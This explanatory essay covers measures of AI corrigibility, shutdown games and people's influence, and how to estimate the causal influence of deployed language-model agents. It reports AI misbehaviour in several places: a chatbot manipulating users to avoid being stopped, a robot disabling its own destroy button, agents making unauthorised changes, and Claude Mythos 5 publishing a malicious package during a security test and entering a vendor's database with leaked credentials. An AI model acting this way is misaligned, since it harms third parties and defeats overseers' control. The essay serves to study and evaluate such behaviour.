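*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure from grids to continuous movement. It uses the measure to assign responsibility after an event and to guide an agent's decisions beforehand.

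### Correcting the agent and correcting the outcome

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility protects people's influence only while the outcome still depends on the system.

Turner's policy-modification corrigibility measures how much people can change an AI system's policy. It is the largest possible mutual information between the policy a person follows now and the policy the AI system has at a chosen later time. An AI system that copies a person's movements does not score higher for it, because its policy of copying never changes.

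Suppose people can reprogram the agent to pursue any one of the four projects. Its corrigibility is 2 bits, and signing the contract doesn't change this. The day after Lock, people could reprogram the agent to pursue B, but the fund would still pay A.

| Position at time 1 | People's influence on the agent's policy | People's influence on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits silently and accepts reprogramming | 2 bits | 2 bits |
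| Agent waits silently and refuses reprogramming | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Agent has taken over and accepts reprogramming | 2 bits | 2 bits, through the agent |
| Agent has locked A and accepts reprogramming | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In a more extreme example from Turner, an AI system could kill a person just before adopting the policy the person had asked for, and its measured corrigibility would still be high. It would also be high if the system adopted the opposite of every policy people requested, because mutual information doesn't require obedience. Turner considered the measure worth having, but unsafe as a target for a capable system.

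### Shutdown games

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) connect correction to its consequences by modeling an AI system that makes a decision, may then receive a request to shut down, and finally decides whether to comply. Carey later called such models shutdown games. One example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might manipulate a user into staying or open a new window after the user asks it to stop.

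The person's utility is U, with 0 as a neutral level. H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system and any sub-agents it has built have shut down. The conditions are:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person asks, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down has a higher expected utility than letting the system continue.
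- Caution: if the system shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least 0. In symbols, E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system doesn't leave the person worse off than neutral on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. The person therefore does at least as well as they would if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral on average.

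Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person wouldn't ask it to shut down if that would cause a disaster. Caution also covers effects that outlast the system. It sets S to 0 but leaves the first decision as it was, so anything the system has already signed, broken or released still counts.

In the fund example, suppose a payment to A is worth −1 to the people affected. After Lock, shutting down the agent doesn't stop the payment, so their expected utility is −1 and the agent fails the test of caution. Checking for obedience wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would shut down when asked. Checking for vigilance wouldn't either, because a vigilant person would have no reason to request a shutdown that gained nothing. If the agent had instead built a delegate that nobody could stop, it would fail obedience, because S = 0 requires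 sub-agents to shut down too.

But caution protects people's welfare, not their ability to choose. If A is worth 1 to them, Lock passes, even if another project would have given them 5. Lock also passes if A is worth 1 with probability 0.97 and −10 with probability 0.03, because the average is still 0.67.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system meeting all three conditions could cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough. The conditions also depend on constant supervision, which may be impractical.

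### Commitments that people want

A rule against removing any option would forbid many useful arrangements. A constitution stops an ordinary majority from passing some laws, a trust stops its beneficiaries from spending the money early, and a vaccination can't be undone.

A commitment can give other people more power than it removes. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can do one of two tasks and a person with two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person presses one at random and gets the task they want half the time, which gives them −1 bit of power. If the robot commits to a different task for each button and labels the buttons, the person has 1 bit. They prove that if there is one perfectly rational person, it is optimal for a robot pursuing the objective they propose to commit immediately to the policy it would have followed anyway.

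A constitution may work similarly when it restricts officials, since everyone else can plan around what officials can't do. This argument doesn't support Lock, which binds the trustees and gives them nothing in return.

An option can also put many other options at risk. Heitzig and Potham describe a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma. If the person can normally achieve 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot supplies the pill only when the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million at each step. The same reasoning could favour a vaccine, which removes one choice but protects the many that a serious illness would take away. This reasoning could also justify a great deal of interference, because the robot decides even if the person understands the risk.

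It also matters whether people chose the commitment themselves. If the trustees order an AI system to sign a contract for A and it refuses, they lose the ability to bind the fund. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot asks for confirmation and eventually obeys. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks twice in the 2025 calculation and once in the 2026 version, which also counts the delay during the final round of confirmations.

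This is a reason to distinguish a contract that the trustees ordered from one that the agent signed for its own purposes. But it doesn't settle what today's trustees may do to their successors. If the contract covers every future payment, later trustees lose their say without having agreed to it, as later voters do under a constitution. Whether that is acceptable depends on who has the right to bind whom, and we can't determine that by counting options.

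### Who caused the loss

After Lock, the trustees have 0 bits of influence whether the agent signed the contract, they signed it themselves, or a clerk signed it by mistake. The figure measures how much influence they have left and doesn't identify what caused the loss.

Feasible action-space reduction is more informative here because it replaces one actor's move with the default and counts the remaining options again. But if two AI systems both sign a contract for A, it gives each a score of 0, as the but-for test does. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups to handle such cases.

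Leaving the agent out also means its own power can grow unnoticed. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that control parts of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels the person can read. The robot hands over those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would only delay the next box. The person gains power with every box, but the robot gains even more.

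### Which people and which choices count

The fund calculations treated the trustees as one body, and the results change if we treat them as individuals. Suppose five trustees choose between projects A and B by majority vote, and each is equally likely to favour either. A trustee gets their way if at least two of the other four agree, which has probability 11/16. With ζ = 2, that trustee's power is log₂ [2 × (11/16)²], or about −0.08 bits. If the agent then locks A, every trustee's power rises to 0, because the outcome is certain.

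An AI system maximising Heitzig and Potham's total would therefore prefer the contract to the vote, although the trustees' collective power would fall from 1 bit to 0. The formula treats uncertainty about colleagues' votes the same as uncertainty about the weather. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could instead measure the collective power of groups. That seems necessary for committees and elections, but someone then has to decide which groups count.

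The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose the trustees also choose among eight designs for the cheque, which gives them 32 possible combinations, or 5 bits. Fixing the project removes 2 of these bits and fixing the design removes 3, so the design counts as the more important choice under this measure. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that people can describe some goals in many more variations than others, which leaves room for mistakes and manipulation. They suggest, as one alternative, making every possible state of the world a goal. This removes the separate list, but the result depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states.

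The objective can even lead an AI system to take away people's control over the system itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A person can achieve 100 goals with the robot's help and fewer without it, and has a 1% chance of pressing a given button at each step. In most cases, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves both buttons working if the chance of destruction is only 0.1% and the person could achieve about 92 of the 100 goals alone.

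Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume it might break down or become corrupted, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, and warn that in very large settings it may be unclear who counts as a person.

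## Estimating influence for AI agents in use

The fund calculations rely on known probabilities and only four possible payments. An evaluator has neither known probabilities nor such a short list of outcomes when studying a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. Such an agent can write code, send messages and schedule jobs that run long after it has stopped.

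Suppose the trustees use an AI agent as a clerk and ask it to pay project A this month. It makes the payment but also schedules a job that will pay A every month from then on. To measure the clerk's influence, an evaluator has to choose the outcomes and a baseline, run or simulate the task with and without the clerk, follow the effects after the clerk's session ends, and work out how much of the difference is due to the clerk.

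### Choosing outcomes and a baseline

The outcomes might be each month's payment, who can change the payment program and what information has left the organisation. The clerk's log covers only its actions during the session, so the evaluator also needs bank records, access lists and the list of scheduled jobs.

Combining many outcomes makes the comparison noisy. Suppose the combined result has 1,000 equally likely values, and the evaluator runs the task 100 times with the agent and 100 times without it. Even if the agent changes nothing, the two sets of results will barely overlap, and the total variation distance between them will average about 0.91. Comparing two batches of runs without the agent would show how much of a score is noise.

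A short list of outcomes is less noisy but can miss things the agent leaves behind. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a software tool create a database table, then deleted it to undo the change. The database still kept a new, empty internal table. That leftover is harmless, but an evaluator who checked only this month's payment would miss the clerk's scheduled job in the same way.

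The baseline could be a world where nobody does the task, where a human clerk does it, or where the agent does only what the trustees asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of side effects, is closest to the last. It lists the changes the user has authorised for each task and counts any others against the agent. This distinguishes the monthly job from the payment the trustees wanted, but it would miss an irrevocable contract they ordered without understanding it.

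Comparing the result with a copy of the starting state is easier, but this baseline has the faults described earlier. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy of a file also erased any edits a colleague had made after the agent's. Deleting a table the agent had created could likewise erase a row someone else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so this comparison would show no effect.

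### Running the task again

An agent in real use produces only one history, which may be unusual. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated a research model that had broken into a real company's systems during a security test. The model recognised the company's name and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

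Detecting small effects requires many runs. If the trustees would choose A with probability 0.97 without the agent, there is about a 5% chance that all 100 runs without it end in a payment to A. The evaluator would then estimate that locking in A has no effect.

Every run also has to start from the same state. *Planarian* (2026), which is about saving and restoring the state of an agent's environment, explains that this state includes files on the local machine, data on remote systems and the agent's context, and that these must be consistent with each other. An evaluator can restore a test database but can't undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

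The alternative is to simulate people and tools, often with another language model. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested how well language models predict the effects of an agent's actions. They were almost always right when an action changed nothing, but they did so badly on actions that changed something that their overall accuracy was only 32.5% to 42.3%. This is a serious problem when comparing runs with and without an agent, because the simulator is likely to make more errors when the agent is active, and the evaluator could mistake those errors for the agent's influence.

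The circumstances should vary between runs too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes how Gemini 3 Flash tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account held too little money. Comparing outcomes for that account alone would give the attempt a score of 0. Repeating the task with different balances would reveal the effect.

### After the session ends

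The clerk's session might last a few minutes, but its first unrequested payment won't go out for a month. The evaluator therefore needs a list of everything the agent left behind, including scheduled jobs, accounts, access keys and running programs, with a label linking each item to the session. Someone also has to keep collecting the results. After a year, other people will have reacted to the payments, and the evaluator can only estimate what those people would have done without the payments.

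Even connecting an agent's actions to each other can be difficult. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to group requests from its business customers' agents into sessions. The company therefore examined 998,481 tool calls individually and found that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and some of the actions may have taken place in simulations.

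This percentage doesn't estimate influence. An email to a customer is irreversible but may change nothing. The clerk's job is reversible, since anyone with access could delete it, but it could pay A for years if nobody notices.

Suppose instead that one agent writes the payment program, another schedules it and a third approves it. If the payments require all three, removing any one of them stops the payments, so each agent's score equals the whole effect. If any one of them would have been enough, each scores 0, as with the two contracts for A. Removing groups of agents as well would distinguish these cases, but ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs.

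### What researchers have measured

No known published study carries out this whole procedure on a language-model agent, although one may exist. The closest work estimates how much an agent's actions reveal about later states, counts unauthorised changes, or classifies actions by whether someone can undo them.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for the first of these. Their quantity, effective empowerment, is

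average of log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

The average is over the states, actions and later states that occur when the agent follows its own policy. Because it is an average, whereas ordinary empowerment is a maximum, it is closer to a measure of the influence the agent exercises than to a count of its options. Song and colleagues nevertheless describe it in terms of options.

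EELMA estimates an agent's influence from transcripts. It converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, then trains a model to distinguish later observations in a run from those in other runs. The model produces scores both with and without the action as input, and the difference between them is the estimate. EELMA doesn't require information about the agent's goal.

Song and colleagues tested the method on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94. They then applied the method to four models using simulated websites. Higher effective empowerment was associated with better performance on three of the four types of site. The exception was a shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices.

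They also tested whether the method could identify important moments. An agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop, and GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The negative value comes from the approximation. This is good evidence that the method can detect an agent gaining access to something, even without instructions to look for logins.

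High scores could also come from activity unrelated to the task. One model left the simulated sites for real ones in 40% of its runs, which raised its score. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

In the fund example, suppose an agent signs for A in half of its recorded runs and waits silently in the rest. The fund pays A with probability 5/8 overall, and signing raises this to 1, so signing scores log₂ (8/5), or about 0.68 bits. If the agent signs in every run, signing scores 0, just as mutual information was 0 for an agent certain to lock A. The estimate would also miss the payment if the recordings ended before time 1.

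*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures side effects more directly, by running 11 models once on each of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included a change the user had not authorised, and about half of these had effects visible outside the organisation. The share of runs with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar numbers of tasks.

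The models made unauthorised changes most often when requests were ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. In runs with ambiguous requests, they made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes averaged 8.4%.

The benchmark replays each agent's changes on a saved copy of the starting state. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but nobody in the simulation responds to the changes and nothing happens after the run. It also records only whether the user authorised a change, not what the change led to. It would count the clerk's monthly job and a stray comment on a support ticket the same way, as unauthorised changes.

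Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of how fully someone could undo each tool's effects. They say exact restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. They put 115 tools in the highest class, whose effects are the hardest to undo. This class includes deliberately sending information to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message.

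These ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were higher than the originals. The ratings describe what a tool could do, so they can help people decide when an agent should ask for approval, but they don't show how much change any agent has caused.

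### A package that ran on 15 systems

The clearest documented case of an agent causing effects it could not undo comes from a security test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model was assigned to break into a fictional company and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

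Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. Anthropic later concluded that all of them probably belonged to security vendors that automatically test new packages in isolated environments. One vendor's system leaked login details, which the model used to enter that vendor's database.

The systems installed the package while the model was still working, so its effects began during the session. But the model didn't choose which systems installed the package, and it couldn't reverse an installation once the code had run. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the session later timed out while the model was preparing another package.

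The basic figures differ between sources. Anthropic reported that the package was available for about an hour. Registry records that the journalist Hakan (2026) examined in *Edition 14* show that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes on 18 July and that it was downloaded 19 times that day. The figure of 19 counts downloads, while 15 counts systems that ran the code, which may explain the difference.

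An option count would have recorded two separate changes. Once a system had run the code, the model could no longer change that outcome, so it had no options left over it. Its options elsewhere grew when it obtained the vendor's login details, much as they did for the agent that logged in to the online shop. After the session timed out, the model had no options at all.

Comparing outcomes would have given a score of 15, since 15 systems ran the code and none would have if the model had not published the package. The baseline is unusually clear because no package with that name existed before. The score would stay at 15 after PyPI removed the package and the session ended, but an evaluator who compared only the registry's contents before and after the test would have found almost no change.

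The figure of 15 comes from a single run. When Anthropic restarted the model from just before it committed to its plan, the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the replays. An estimate made at that point would have had to include runs where the model published nothing and runs where more people installed the package before PyPI removed it.

The model's beliefs don't affect the outcome comparison, since fifteen systems ran the code whichever of Anthropic's two explanations is right. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After further investigation, it concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

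Attribution is harder because the causes overlap. None of the 15 systems would have run the code without both the model's decision to publish and the configuration mistake. Each therefore scores 15 when removed separately, and the two scores add up to 30 although only 15 systems were involved. The vendor's leak made no difference to the installations, but the model would not have entered the database without it.

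The affected organisations could not have supplied the data for this comparison alone. The model's attack on the vendor was one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed together, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of 141,006 test runs. That search missed a batch of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident from January.
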